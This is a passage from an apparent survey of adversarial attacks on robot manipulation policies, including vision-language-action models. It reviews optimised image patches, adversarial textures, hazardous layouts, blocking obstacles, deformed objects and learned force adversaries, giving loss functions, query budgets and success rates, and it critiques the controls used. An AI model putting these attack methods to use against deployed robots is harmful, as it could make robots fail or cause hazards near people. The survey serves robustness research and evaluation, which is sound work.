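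$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big|\cos(v_i,w_j)-\cos(v'_i,w_j)\big|$$

The vectors $v'_i$ come from the image with the patch. This attack, EDPA, needs the encoders' weights but not those of the large network behind them, so the term "model-agnostic" is somewhat overstated. EDPA still requires less access than UADA, which needs all the weights.

Lu and colleagues also attack visual representations, with additional terms that draw the network's attention to the patch. They give a mathematical reason why such an attack should transfer. Suppose that the target's representation is a linear function of the source's, given by a matrix $A$, plus an error that the patch changes by at most $e$. If the patch shifts the source's representation by $\Delta z$, it shifts the target's by $\Delta g$ with

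$$\|\Delta g\|\ge\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|-e$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector. A linear map explained about 65% of the variation between two policies' representations. The remaining 35% may make $e$ large, and $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is close to zero if the target ignores even one direction that the source uses. The bound can then fall below zero and guarantee nothing. A shifted representation also doesn't have to produce a failed task.

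Lu and colleagues made all the patches using a version of OpenVLA trained on the Long suite, then used them against other policies. The table gives success rates averaged over the four suites, and each average is based on 400 runs. The middle column shows results for the most damaging of six action-error patches.

| Target policy | No patch | Best action-error patch | Representation patch |
|---|---|---|---|
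| OpenVLA-OFT, one network for all suites | 98% | 41% | 6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one network per suite | 97% | 61% | 44% |
| π0 | 92% | 89% | 86% |

The representation patch transferred best on average, but mostly to models closely related to the source model. It lowered the success rate of π0, which has a different architecture and different training data, by only six percentage points. On the Long suite, whose images were used to optimise the patches, four of the six action-error patches were about as effective as the representation patch, reducing the success rate of the separately trained OpenVLA-OFT to 3–4%.

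In further tests with patches optimised on photographs of real robots, leaving out the representation objective raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 61.5% to 85.75%. Leaving out either the attention term or the word-meaning term changed it by no more than two percentage points. Patch size had a much larger effect, with the success rate falling from 80% when the patch covered 3% of the image to 21% when it covered 10%.

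### The first denoising step

Policies that generate actions by flow matching had a reputation for withstanding patches. *DRIFT* challenges this with a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist image, which covers part of the gripper. The attack targets only the first of the ten steps in which π0 turns noise $\epsilon$ into actions:

$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{o,\epsilon}\,\big\|v_\theta(\epsilon,0,o_p)-v_\theta(\epsilon,0,o)\big\|^2$$

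where $o_p$ is the observation with the patch. At this point the network has only noise and the observation to go on. If its training were perfect, its output would be $\mathbb{E}[a\,|\,o]-\epsilon$, the average demonstrated action for that observation minus the noise. The noise cancels in the difference, so the objective measures how far the patch shifts the policy's average action. In effect it is an action-error attack that avoids the long chain of steps.

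π0 completed 95% of tasks without a patch. Of the tasks it could otherwise complete, the patch ruined 99.8% and a random patch of the same size 3.7%. An attack on the final actions, calculated through all ten steps, ruined only 13%. EDPA ruined 25%, with a patch four times as large. The newer π0.5 withstood the small patch better, but one of 64 by 64 pixels ruined 99% of its tasks.

Against π0.5, the attack on the final actions caused an average of 35% of tasks in the Spatial suite to fail, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points over three random seeds. Figures like these arise when one patch causes most tasks to fail and the other two affect very few. Studies that optimise a single patch per method can't measure this variation.

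Attacking several denoising steps at once did no more damage than attacking one. When the researchers targeted the first three steps together, the patch made π0 fail 78% of its tasks. The gradients for early and late steps partly point in opposite directions, so adding them weakens the signal. In a further test with three steps, removing the conflicting parts of the gradients raised the failure rate from 92% to 100%. Attacks on any one of the first six steps worked about equally well, but attacking the first takes the least computation.

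This result seems to conflict with that of Pan and colleagues, who found that adding intermediate velocities strengthened their attack on π0.5. But they kept the final actions in the objective and computed a new change to the full image each time the robot planned. A fixed patch has to work in all situations with far fewer pixels, which may make conflicting gradients more harmful to the attack.

In five recorded runs, the robot consistently closed its gripper after about four control steps, compared with 46 normally, and then moved around without coming near the object. When π0 processed the word "bowl", the patch received 28–33% of its attention to the wrist image, compared with under 2% for the same region without the patch. Attention maps are weak evidence of causes, but the robot would behave in much the same way if the gripper appeared in the image to be somewhere else or already holding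 something.

These patches transferred poorly between models. One prepared on π0 caused π0.5 to fail 9% of its tasks, and one prepared on π0.5 caused π0 to fail 25%. All of these tests were in simulation, with the patch at a fixed position in the image. A real sticker on the gripper would also stay roughly in place, but the light on it would change, and the fingers or a held object might cover it.

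### Natural-looking patches

Most optimised patches look like coloured noise, which a person could easily spot. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used an image-generating diffusion model to make less conspicuous ones. They start from an ordinary picture, add noise to a compressed version $z$ of it, and let the model remove the noise in small steps. After each step, they shift the result in a direction that brings the robot closer to an action chosen by the attacker:

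$$z_{t-1}=\text{denoise}\big(0.8\,z_t+0.2\,z_t^{\text{clean}}\big)-s\,g_t$$

Here $z_t^{\text{clean}}$ comes from the same process without an attack and keeps the patch close to an ordinary picture. The vector $g_t$ points in the direction that makes the attack worse, and $s$ is the step size. With the policy's weights, the attacker can compute $g_t$ exactly. Otherwise, they can estimate it by trying $K$ random variations $\epsilon_k$ of the patch and recording the loss $L_k$ that each one causes:

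$$g_t\;\propto\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(L_k-b)\,\epsilon_k$$

Each update moves the patch away from variations with a loss above the reference value $b$ and toward those with a loss below it. This kind of black-box attack requires no stand-in policy but many queries. Han and colleagues used 2,048 queries per update and 100 updates, or about 205,000 queries for one patch. An attacker could hardly make that many queries by watching a robot work, and would need access to the policy as an online service or a program they can run.

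With full access to the models, the patches made OpenVLA and π0-fast fail in every run. In the black-box setting, π0-fast again failed in every run and OpenVLA failed in 86%. The attack accounts for only part of that 86%, because OpenVLA also failed in 23.5% of runs with no patch and in 39.5% with an ordinary picture in the same place. In the Long suite, the ordinary picture alone raised failures to 67%, and the black-box attack added only 13 percentage points.

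The researchers also counted how often the robot performed the action the attack was meant to cause, such as standing still. OpenVLA performed it in 25% of steps without a patch, 67% under the black-box attack and 82% under the white-box attack. This measure is better evidence of control than the failure rate, since a robot can fail in many ways.

These patches scored as more natural than earlier ones on software measures of image quality. Han and colleagues do not report testing whether people would notice them, and even a natural-looking picture could attract attention if it were on a workbench for no clear reason.

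### An attacker who sees only the start of a run

The attacks described so far use images from complete runs. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker has only the first 10 to 40 frames and must disrupt the rest of the run with one fixed patch. They place the patch where the policy pays most attention to the scene. They then optimise it to draw the policy's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the robot's path. To bend the path, they compare 100 possible directions of movement, pick the one that would bend it most sharply, and optimise the patch to turn the robot's actions that way.

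When the attack had ten frames to work from, OpenVLA failed in 59% of simulated runs on average, and with 30 frames it failed in 81%. UADA, given the same 30 frames, caused failure in only 59%. These figures are hard to compare with those of other studies. For example, UADA with ten frames caused failure in 12% of runs in the Long suite, far below the 46% that Han and colleagues report for OpenVLA without any patch, so the two groups' unattacked policies must have performed differently.

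Wang and colleagues call the attacker's access grey-box, but the method uses the policy's attention maps and gradients, which usually requires having the weights. Timing is another obstacle, because optimising a patch from 30 frames took 47–53 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. A robot that takes 20 steps a second would finish even the longest permitted run, 520 steps, in 26 seconds. The attacker would need a slower robot or one that repeats the same task, plus time to print the patch.

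### A patch under the object, tested on five policies

Liu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using a 25 cm square patch placed under an object that the robot had to handle. They prepared the patch on Fast-WAM, the world action model mentioned earlier, using demonstrations from the Long suite. They then tested it on Fast-WAM and four other policies, with 400 runs for each policy and condition. Two of the four, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, are also world action models.

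The optimisation acts on the last internal vectors before FastWAM reads off its next 32 actions. Let $h$ be these vectors without the patch and $h_p$ with it. One version of the patch maximises the relative distance $D_R=\|h_p-h\|/\|h\|$, and a separately optimised version maximises $D_C=1-\cos\psi$, where $\psi$ is the angle between $h$ and $h_p$. The two are related by

$$D_R^2=(\rho-1)^2+2\rho\,(1-\cos\psi),\qquad \rho=\|h_p\|/\|h\|$$

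so the first responds to changes in both length and direction, and the second to direction alone. Neither specifies a wrong action, which allows the same patch to serve tasks that need different movements.

The researchers also adapted four earlier patch attacks to FastWAM, keeping the patches the same size and in the same position. The table gives average success rates and shows the most damaging of the four attacks for each policy.

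| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Best earlier method | Distance version | Angle version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 41.8% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 55.3% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 34.8% | 24.3% | 26.0% |

π0's success rate fell from 93% to about 25%, although the attacker used no information from it. The random patch is essential for interpreting this. It contains no optimised pattern, yet it lowered π0 to 76% and the source policy to 62%. For FastWAM, more than half of the total drop therefore needed no optimisation. In the Spatial suite, FastWAM succeeded 55% of the time with the random patch and 58% with the distance version, so there the optimised pattern added nothing measurable.

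In other cases the pattern clearly mattered. In the Object suite, Cosmos Policy and LaWAM completed every run with the random patch, but with the optimised patches Cosmos Policy completed 7–8% of runs and LaWAM 16–20%. These results are the study's clearest evidence that a pattern optimised on one policy can disable a very different one.

The ranking of methods is less certain. With 400 runs, a success rate has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so the differences between the distance and angle versions are mostly too small to interpret. The researchers also optimised each version once, and the uneven results in *DRIFT* suggest that a second optimisation could give different results.

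Lu and colleagues' method reduced π0's success rate to 49% in this test, compared with 86% in their own transfer test. The new test used a different source policy and put the patch under the object, whereas Lu and colleagues had chosen positions that didn't cover any objects. Placement may therefore matter at least as much as the objective.

### Choosing which object the robot mishandles

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of placement by moving the same patches to three other fixed positions on the table. With the distance version of the patch, FastWAM's success rate was 76–85% at these positions, compared with 35% when the patch was under the object. The success rate of π0 was 50–77%, compared with 24%. They did not test a random patch at these positions, but their main results allow a partial comparison. FastWAM did worse with a random patch under the object than with the optimised patch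 at any of the three other positions. A large patch under the object, whatever its pattern, changes the part of the image that the robot needs most for grasping.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles. They took the six tasks in LIBERO that involve two movable objects and put the patch under the second one. With the distance version, the five policies completed 10 of 300 runs, and the robot handled the first object correctly in 253 of the 290 failures (87%). With the angle version, it did so in 265 of 293 failures (90%).

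The patch seems to disrupt mainly the object on top of it. The effect was weakest for π0, which handled the first object correctly in 63–69% of its failed runs. This test again had no random patch for comparison. Random patches under objects harmed every policy in the main test, so some of this selectivity may come from the patch's placement rather than its optimised pattern.

Controls from the other studies show how much the effect of an unoptimised patch varies. The table converts their results to average success rates.

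| Policy and patch | Attacker's access | No patch | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, small patch over the gripper | White-box | 95% | 92% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, noise patch away from the objects | White-box | 77% | 72% | 1% |
| OpenVLA, natural-looking patch | White-box | 77% | 61% | 0% |
| π0, 25 cm patch under an object | Black-box | 93% | 76% | 24% |
| FastWAM, 25 cm patch under an object | White-box | 96% | 62% | 35% |

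Unoptimised patches reduced performance by 3 to 33 points. For OpenVLA, an ordinary picture did more harm than random noise, so part of a natural-looking patch's effect may come from its being a picture. Evaluations should therefore compare an optimised patch with an unoptimised one of the same size, in the same position and of a similar style.

### Textured objects

A patterned object such as a bottle has something to show from every side, whereas a flat patch nearly disappears when the camera looks at it edge-on. Lee and colleagues optimised the texture of a simulated mustard bottle so that a robot would approach it instead of a can of tomato soup. The robot was a free-floating gripper with a wrist camera. The main part of the loss is

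$$L=1-\cos(h,d)+0.1\,\|x_{\text{bottle}}-x_{\text{next}}\|$$

where $h$ is the direction in which the gripper would point after the policy's next action, $d$ is the direction from there to the bottle and $x_{\text{next}}$ is the gripper's next position. Minimising it makes the gripper turn towards the bottle and move closer. This creates a feedback loop in the attacker's favour, since the bottle takes up more of the image with every step. A second term shifts the regions that influence the policy's action from the can to the bottle.

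A texture also has to work at all distances, and the best patterns for near and far views can conflict. Lee and colleagues optimised the texture on distant views first, to establish coarse shapes, and gradually moved to close views to add detail. They took the views from short runs in which the robot was reacting to the current texture, so the optimisation covered the positions that the attack would cause. Patches optimised on recorded demonstrations cover these positions poorly, because the demonstrations contain few images of a robot going off course.

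They report that the attack also transfers to black-box targets and works in the real world. But their main victim policy was trained by reinforcement learning, not imitation, and only had to reach the can. The attack uses only the policy's weights and actions, so in principle it should also apply to an imitation policy. How well it would work is uncertain, because policies trained by reinforcement learning have practised in states that a demonstrator would never visit.

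*Tex3D* (2026) and *UniTexture* (2026) attack VLAs with adversarial textures on objects. *UniTexture* seeks a single texture that works across tasks and, as Liu and colleagues describe it, can steer a policy towards actions chosen by the attacker. They also note that such textures stay consistent between camera views but are tied to the shape of the object, whereas a flat patch can go under any object.

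### From simulation to real robots

Some results labelled "physical" did not involve a real robot. Lu and colleagues use the term for patches optimised on photographs of real robots and then tested in the LIBERO simulator. These patches were weaker than those optimised on simulated images. In the version of OpenVLA-OFT that uses one network for all suites, the success rate was 40% with the photograph-based patches and 6% with the simulation-based ones. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the mechanics of real robots, which can smooth out wrong commands, but that can't explain a difference measured in a simulator. A mismatch between the photographs and the simulated test images is a more likely cause. Han and colleagues also use "physical" this way in their tables.

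The only trials with substantial numbers come from Wang and colleagues. They printed an 18 cm patch, mounted it on a rigid support and ran OpenVLA on a real arm with a camera overhead. Each task had 50 runs per condition:

| Task | No patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle of dressing into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |

These drops are far too large to be due to chance, and similar in size to those in simulation. However, the set-up favoured the attacker. The camera didn't move and the patch faced it almost directly, so perspective hardly changed during a run. It is not known whether a printed patch would work as well against a wrist camera.

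Wang and colleagues didn't test an unoptimised print of the same size. The largest effect of an unoptimised patch in the simulations was 33 points, a little over half of the 60-point drop in the first task. The simulations used a different robot and policy, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that both the pattern and the mere presence of a large unfamiliar object could have contributed.

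Han and colleagues tested a printed patch against a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. Within one run, the arm stopped when they placed the patch in the camera's view, carried on when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch's presence caused the stops. It doesn't show that the optimised pattern was necessary, because they didn't try an ordinary picture in the same place.

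Lu and colleagues tested their patch on three real tasks, and the robot failed in every attacked run, wherever the patch was placed. Liu and colleagues also printed both of their patches and report that these disrupted a real robot. A printed random patch would be easy to add to any of these trials and would separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of the printed sheet itself.

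## Experiments that change objects, layout or forces

When someone moves a bowl, bends a plug or leans on the robot's arm, the sensor readings are still accurate, but the demonstrated movement may no longer work, and sometimes no movement can complete the task.

### Keeping the task solvable

A robot's failure is informative only if the changed task is still possible. A useful measure is therefore the gap between the policy $\pi$ and a competent reference controller $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the same changed world $e$:

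$$G(e)=S(\pi_{\text{ref}},e)-S(\pi,e)$$

Here $S$ is the success rate. A search that only minimises $S(\pi,e)$ tends to move towards environments where the task is impossible, and the gap is zero because no policy succeeds.

The reference can be a person steering the robot, a motion planner or a retrained policy. If any of them succeeds even once, the task is possible, though a better controller might still succeed where they all fail. The reference should have the same arm and sensors as the policy being tested, because someone who knows that a can is full of sand has an advantage over a policy that sees only the label. In imitation learning, the demonstrator is an obvious candidate because they can steer the same arm through the changed task using the same camera images.

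Yuan, Stork and colleagues (2018), in *Rearrangement with Nonprehensile Manipulation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to push a cube around obstacles to a target. To check that the task could be done, they required at least one open path to the target and compared the policy with a human expert doing the same task. *RedVLA* (2026), which tests VLAs in altered scenes, uses a weaker check. It discards a simulated layout if objects fall off the work surface or overlap by more than 10 mm, which ensures that the scene is physically possible but not that a robot can complete the task there.

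### Moved objects

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough search over layouts. It tests three VLAs, so it gives direct evidence about imitation policies. The method describes each scene in LIBERO's Spatial suite with 25 numbers, which cover the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and some colours. An evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, draws eight scenes from a Gaussian distribution over these numbers, runs the policy four times in each and shifts the distribution towards scenes that cause more failures. The full method also favours scenes that produce unusual activations inside the policy, which stops the search from finding the same failure repeatedly.

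If a sampled layout contradicts the instruction, for instance by separating "the bowl next to the plate" from the plate, the program moves the objects as little as possible to match the instruction.

A scene counts only if the policy both fails and succeeds at least once in the four runs. The policy's own success proves that the scene is solvable, but this rule excludes many hard scenes. A scene that the policy solves 10% of the time has only a 34% chance of counting.

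The table gives success rates in new runs on scenes that passed:

| Policy | Default scenes | Random scenes near the default | Search for failures | Search for varied failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-fast | 97% | 29% | 28% | 55% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 56% | 46% | 47% |
| π0.5 | 98% | 77% | 55% | 38% |

The random scenes went through the same filter, so π0.5's 77% success rate covers only random scenes where it had already failed at least once, and its rate across all random scenes was presumably higher. Searching helped the attacker most against π0.5. For π0-fast, the random scenes that passed the filter were as damaging as those from the plain search for failures. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes from the whole permitted range, π0-fast failed so consistently that no scene passed the filter in 3,200 runs. An attacker hardly needs an optimiser to make such a policy fail, although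 some of those scenes may have been impossible to complete.

Because the search changed the camera and lighting along with the objects, these results don't show how much damage the layout did by itself.

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) changed only the layout. The attacker may rearrange the objects already in the scene but may not add any, alter the instruction or touch the robot. For example, a robot told to clear a desk might pull away an object that now supports something heavy. The attack was tested on four VLAs and ACT, all imitation policies. Each of 143 templates produced a safe layout, a trap and a control, in which the same objects moved by a similar distance without creating a hazard. In the desk example, the control could place the heavy object beside the other object instead of on top of it.

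The five policies completed 81–96% of tasks in the safe layouts. They caused the hazard in 79–93% of the traps and in at most 1.4% of the controls, so unfamiliar positions alone can't explain the result. In more than 90% of cases, a policy's first eight actions were identical in the safe layout and the trap. Two of the VLAs behaved similarly on real robots, with 60 trials per condition.

Liu, Lei and colleagues sampled layouts from hand-written templates and didn't search for the worst one. They kept a trap only if the normal action set it off, so a policy that repeats its normal action will trigger the trap. The experiment therefore measures how often policies fail to change their behaviour. The episodes are short, at most 16 steps, and the exact matches suggest a coarse set of actions.

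Their rules require the task to remain feasible, but none of the checks on each scene requires anyone to finish it safely. The checks confirm only that the trap doesn't collapse on its own, that the normal action triggers it, and that five volunteers find it plausible. People shown 30 of the scenes distinguished hazardous from harmless ones with 95.7% balanced accuracy. The images evidently contained enough information to notice the danger, but this doesn't prove that there was a safe way to finish the task.

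### Obstacles in the arm's way

The first studies of added obstacles were on motion planners, programs that compute a collision-free path from a geometric model of the scene. One attack in *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues, King's College London, 2024) makes subtle changes to the surroundings so that the planner finds no valid path, according to *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025).

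That method queries the planner repeatedly while it optimises the obstacles. Tang, Hao and colleagues (*Occluding the Solution Space*, 2026) use only the arm's geometry. They sample 15,000 arm positions and record how often the arm passes through each small cube of space, giving more weight to positions where it can move freely. They then place boxes with 5 cm sides one at a time, each where it covers the most remaining weight. Every box must stay at least 10 cm from the starting position and the goal.

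This finds bottlenecks efficiently. To block one common planner, RRT, completely in one of the test scenes took an average of 4.1 boxes, compared with 12.4 for the method of Wu and colleagues and 50.8 for random placement. The researchers also tried the boxes on OpenVLA and π0.5:

| Boxes | OpenVLA, random | OpenVLA, optimised | π0.5, random | π0.5, optimised | Three planners, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
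| 1 | 46% | 34% | 59% | 47% | 62–83% |
| 3 | 44% | 0% | 58% | 14% | 22–65% |
| 5 | 43% | 0% | 52% | 0% | 0% |

We can judge whether the attack was fair from the planners' results. With three optimised boxes, the planners still found a path in 22–65% of attempts, so a route existed in the scenes they faced. If the VLAs faced comparable scenes, OpenVLA's complete failure there came from the policy, not from a blocked path. With five boxes, the planners failed in all 4,500 attempts. They had only five seconds per attempt, so this doesn't prove that no path was left, but we can learn very little about the VLAs from their 0% success rates with five boxes. Tang and colleagues define a successful attack as one that leaves no path to the goal, so their method is useful for finding when a task becomes impossible but not for testing the policy beyond that point.

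Increasing the number of randomly placed boxes from one to five barely affected OpenVLA, but three boxes in optimised positions stopped it completely. The comparison has no condition without boxes, so we can't tell how much harm the random ones did.

Planners and VLAs also failed differently. The planners reported finding no path, while the VLAs slowed down near the boxes, drifted into them and then oscillated or got stuck.

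### Altered shapes

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail. They choose some points on its surface to move and others to hold fixed, and software bends the rest of the surface smoothly to match. With $M$ for the original shape, $D_\theta$ for the deformation and $J$ for the success rate in simulation, the search looks for

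$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta J\big(\pi,D_\theta(M)\big)$$

The method tests a set of candidate shapes, keeps the most damaging ones, moves a random subset of their points and repeats. It needs neither gradients nor the policy's weights. A vision-language model can suggest which points to move, and an optional constraint limits how far they move on average.

The attack mainly targeted Contact-GraspNet, a network that predicts where to grasp an object, and reinforcement-learned policies that insert a plug into a socket. For grasping, the search reduced success by an average of 76% relative to the original shapes of 22 household objects, or 58% with the movement limit. Random deformations of the same points reduced success by 65%, so the search made the attack stronger, but much of the damage needed no optimisation.

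The researchers then 3D-printed two of the altered plugs and ran 40 trials with each on a real arm. Success fell from 90% with the normal plug to 22.5% and 55%. After further training in simulation on the altered plugs, the policy succeeded 90% and 82.5% of the time on the same real shapes. Among these experiments, this is the best demonstration that the altered task can still be done, because the same arm succeeded with the same kind of policy. Grasping success also fell with printed versions of two household objects, from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver. These shapes were not checked in the same way and may simply be harder to hold.

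The search would work unchanged on an imitation policy, since it uses only the outcomes of simulated runs, but the numbers would not apply to one. The insertion policy in the real trials received positions but no images of the plug, so the new shape could affect it only through contact. A camera-based imitation policy would see the altered plug, which might help it adjust or confuse it further.

### Weight and friction

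*RoboAda* (2026) tested several trained policies, including the world action model Cosmos Policy, by changing the physics without altering the images. In a pilot test, making the objects 20 times heavier or cutting friction to a tenth had no effect on success.

The simulated objects were very light to begin with, so this result shows less robustness than it seems to. The researchers also multiplied the masses by 100 and 200, which gave median weights of 2.3 and 4.5 kg. The original median was therefore about 23 grams, and 20 times that is under half a kilogram. The real arm on which LIBERO's simulated arm is modelled has a rated load of 3 kg, so a failure at 4.5 kg could be due to the arm rather than the policy. Only a test with a reference controller could settle that.

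These experiments tested fixed multiples and did not search for the worst case. For a single quantity such as mass, the worst case usually lies at one end of the permitted range, so trying a few values finds it almost as well as a search would. A search would help more if the attacker could choose where in the object to hide the weight, or which surface to make slippery.

Policies seem to do little to prepare for a heavy object, even when warned. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) examined seven policies and found that their internal activations contain information about mass and friction. But when the researchers made an object heavier and indicated this in the instruction or the image, the lifting commands generally changed no more than they did between repeated runs with the original weight. Where they did change more, the changes depended on the wording or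 appearance of the cue rather than the weight. Any compensation would then have to come from the fast controller below the policy, or from the policy's response once the arm lags behind its commands.

### Pushes on the arm or the object

A disturbance can also arrive while the robot is working. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, trained an adversary by reinforcement learning to interfere with a robot claw that had to turn an object by 180 degrees. The claw's joints carry out

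$$a=\hat a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

where $\hat a$ is the policy's action, $\bar a$ is the adversary's, and both range from −1 to 1. The amplitude $\alpha$ limits the attack. The victim was an ordinary reinforcement-learned policy, and the researchers compared it with a second policy that had trained against the adversary.

At an amplitude of 0.8, the ordinary policy still turned the object by about 150 degrees when $\bar a$ was random noise, but it failed completely against the learned adversary. Random pushes do less damage because they partly cancel out, as random pixel changes do.

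At amplitudes between 0.2 and 0.6, the ordinary policy failed under attack, but the second policy still completed the task. The disturbed task was therefore solvable, and the failures were due to the ordinary policy. Both policies failed at amplitudes above 0.8, where the adversary may have made the task impossible.

*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) tests imitation policies against a learned adversary. One policy is a simple network that learned to hammer from 20 demonstrations. The others are transformers that learned to stack cubes, turn taps or insert pegs from roughly 1,000 demonstrations each. In the hammering task, the adversary can disturb each axis by at most 0.2, on a scale where the policy's own actions run from −1 to 1. The limit is 0.005 for cubes and taps and 0.002 for pegs. Because these limits differ by up to a factor of 100, success rates in different tasks are weak evidence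 of which policy is more robust.

Training such an adversary took 100,000 to a million steps of interaction. At 20 steps per second, that would be 1.4 to 14 hours of continuous attacks on a real robot, so an attacker would probably need a good simulation of the task.

For diffusion policies, *Spatial Attention* (2026) moved the target object instead of the arm. In modified versions of Robomimic's Lift and Can tasks, the object slides sideways when the gripper gets close. In a real-world version, a motorised slider carries a cube in one of five directions while the robot tries to grasp it. The paper's method varies how much of each action chunk the robot carries out before taking a new image, depending on how sensitive the policy is to the current one. It succeeded more often than all the methods it was compared with. This fits the ball example, in which the effect of a push just after a reading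 grew unnoticed until the next reading. However, the object's movement was scripted, and an attacker could choose a more damaging moment or direction.

### An opposing person or robot

A person can interfere in more ways than a fixed push can. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, studied a simulated robot that scratches an itch on a seated person's arm. The victim was a reinforcement-learned policy that succeeded nearly every time with the simulated person it had trained with. The researchers then trained a new simulated person $\pi'_H$ to make the robot fail while still moving like the original person $\pi_H$:

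$$\max_{\pi'_H}\big[-R(\pi_R,\pi'_H)-\lambda D(\pi'_H\,\|\,\pi_H)\big]$$

$R$ is the reward that the robot policy $\pi_R$ earns, and $D$ measures how easily a neural network can tell the two people's movements apart. With $\lambda=0$, the person acts only to lower the robot's reward. As $\lambda$ grows, their movements become more natural and usually less harmful. Repeating the search for many values of $\lambda$ gives a curve of the worst robot performance at each level of naturalness. He and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, with a smaller area meaning a more robust robot.

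The search found many movements that looked fairly natural but still caused failures. The researchers compared these results with those of real people in virtual reality. Eight newcomers used the robot normally, and one of the researchers deliberately tried to make it fail. At any level of naturalness, the search found failures at least as bad as theirs. But "natural" here means similar to a simulated person, and the same measure might misjudge a patient with a tremor.

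Natural movements can also make the task impossible. Someone who keeps pulling their arm away can prevent any robot from scratching it. Retraining the robot on the failures the researchers had found reduced the area from 0.630 to 0.473, so a better policy could handle some of those movements. The remaining area may include cases where no policy would have succeeded. For those cases, it would be fairer to judge whether the robot avoided hurting the person, since it can usually stop even if it can't finish the task.

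Jian and colleagues also trained a second robot arm to obstruct one that was picking up a block. In *White box and black box adversarial attacks to obstacle avoidance* (2023), an attacking robot disturbs the sensor readings of a mobile robot that is trying to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. Neither study tested an imitation policy. The search method of He and colleagues would also work on an imitation policy, because it needs only repeated interaction and a score. Recordings of cooperative people would give such a policy few examples of resistance to learn from, but how much resistance would harm its performance is an open question.

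### The evidence for imitation policies

Direct evidence exists for most kinds of mechanical change, but its depth varies:

| Change | Imitation policies tested | How the researchers chose the change |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions, with camera and lighting | Three VLAs | Search using the policy's failures |
| Hazardous arrangements | Four VLAs and ACT | Samples from templates |
| Added boxes | OpenVLA and π0.5 | Search using the arm's geometry |
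| Shape | None | Search using the victim's failures |
| Weight and friction | Several, including Cosmos Policy | Fixed multiples |
| Disturbances during movement | A simple cloned network and transformers | Learned adversary |
| Object moved during the grasp | Diffusion policies | Script |
| Opposing person or robot | None | Learned adversary |

The evidence is strongest for layout, where three independent groups found large effects on VLAs. It is much weaker for forces, and the evidence for altered shapes and human opponents comes from policies that were not trained by imitation. Cloned policies should, in theory, cope worse with a push or a misshapen plug than reinforcement-learned policies, which have had more practice at recovering.

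Most worst-case searches have also been run only in simulation. The real-robot trials in *EnvTrap* and *Spatial Attention* used prepared layouts and a scripted slider. Tang and colleagues tested their optimised boxes on a real arm controlled by a planner.

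## Benchmarks that apply sensor and physical changes to the same policies

Attack studies use different policies, tasks and limits, so their results can't be combined to show whether false sensor readings or physical disturbances do more harm. A few benchmarks apply both kinds of change to the same trained policies. Most of them sample the changes instead of searching for the worst one, so they measure robustness to ordinary variation rather than to attacks.

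### Camera position and starting pose

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten policies on 10,030 variants of LIBERO's 40 tasks, varying seven factors one at a time. The table gives success rates for two of those policies and later results for π0.5 listed in *Faster-WAM* (2026).

| Factor | Size of the change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | External camera up to twice as far away, moved 15–75° around the scene, or turned by 2–10° | 56% | 14% | 75% |
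| Image noise | Five strengths of blur, fog or distortion | 76% | 79% | 90% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 89% | 85% | 97% |
| Background | New textures for the room or table | 93% | 81% | 95% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved or turned | 74% | 69% | 86% |
| Starting pose | Joint angles changed by 0.1–0.5 (presumably radians) | 32% | 6% | 78% |
| Instruction | Reworded | 80% | 59% | 86% |

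Moving the camera is a sensor change because the scene and the correct movement stay the same, while a new starting pose is a mechanical change. Across the ten policies, these two changes caused the largest average drops in success, 62 percentage points for the camera and 60 for the starting pose, compared with 40 for image noise and 30 for layout. Newer policies are less vulnerable to both. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96% success under changed starting poses and 88% overall.

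*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies 42 kinds of change to eight LIBERO tasks and tests 17 policies. Its results allow a check on whether the two benchmarks agree:

| Policy | Camera: LIBERO-Plus | Camera: LIBERO-Pro2.0 | Starting pose: LIBERO-Plus | Starting pose: LIBERO-Pro2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75% | 0% | 78% | 79% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56% | 15% | 32% | 43% |
| π0 | 14% | 59% | 6% | 34% |
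| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 10% | 65% | 39% | 70% |

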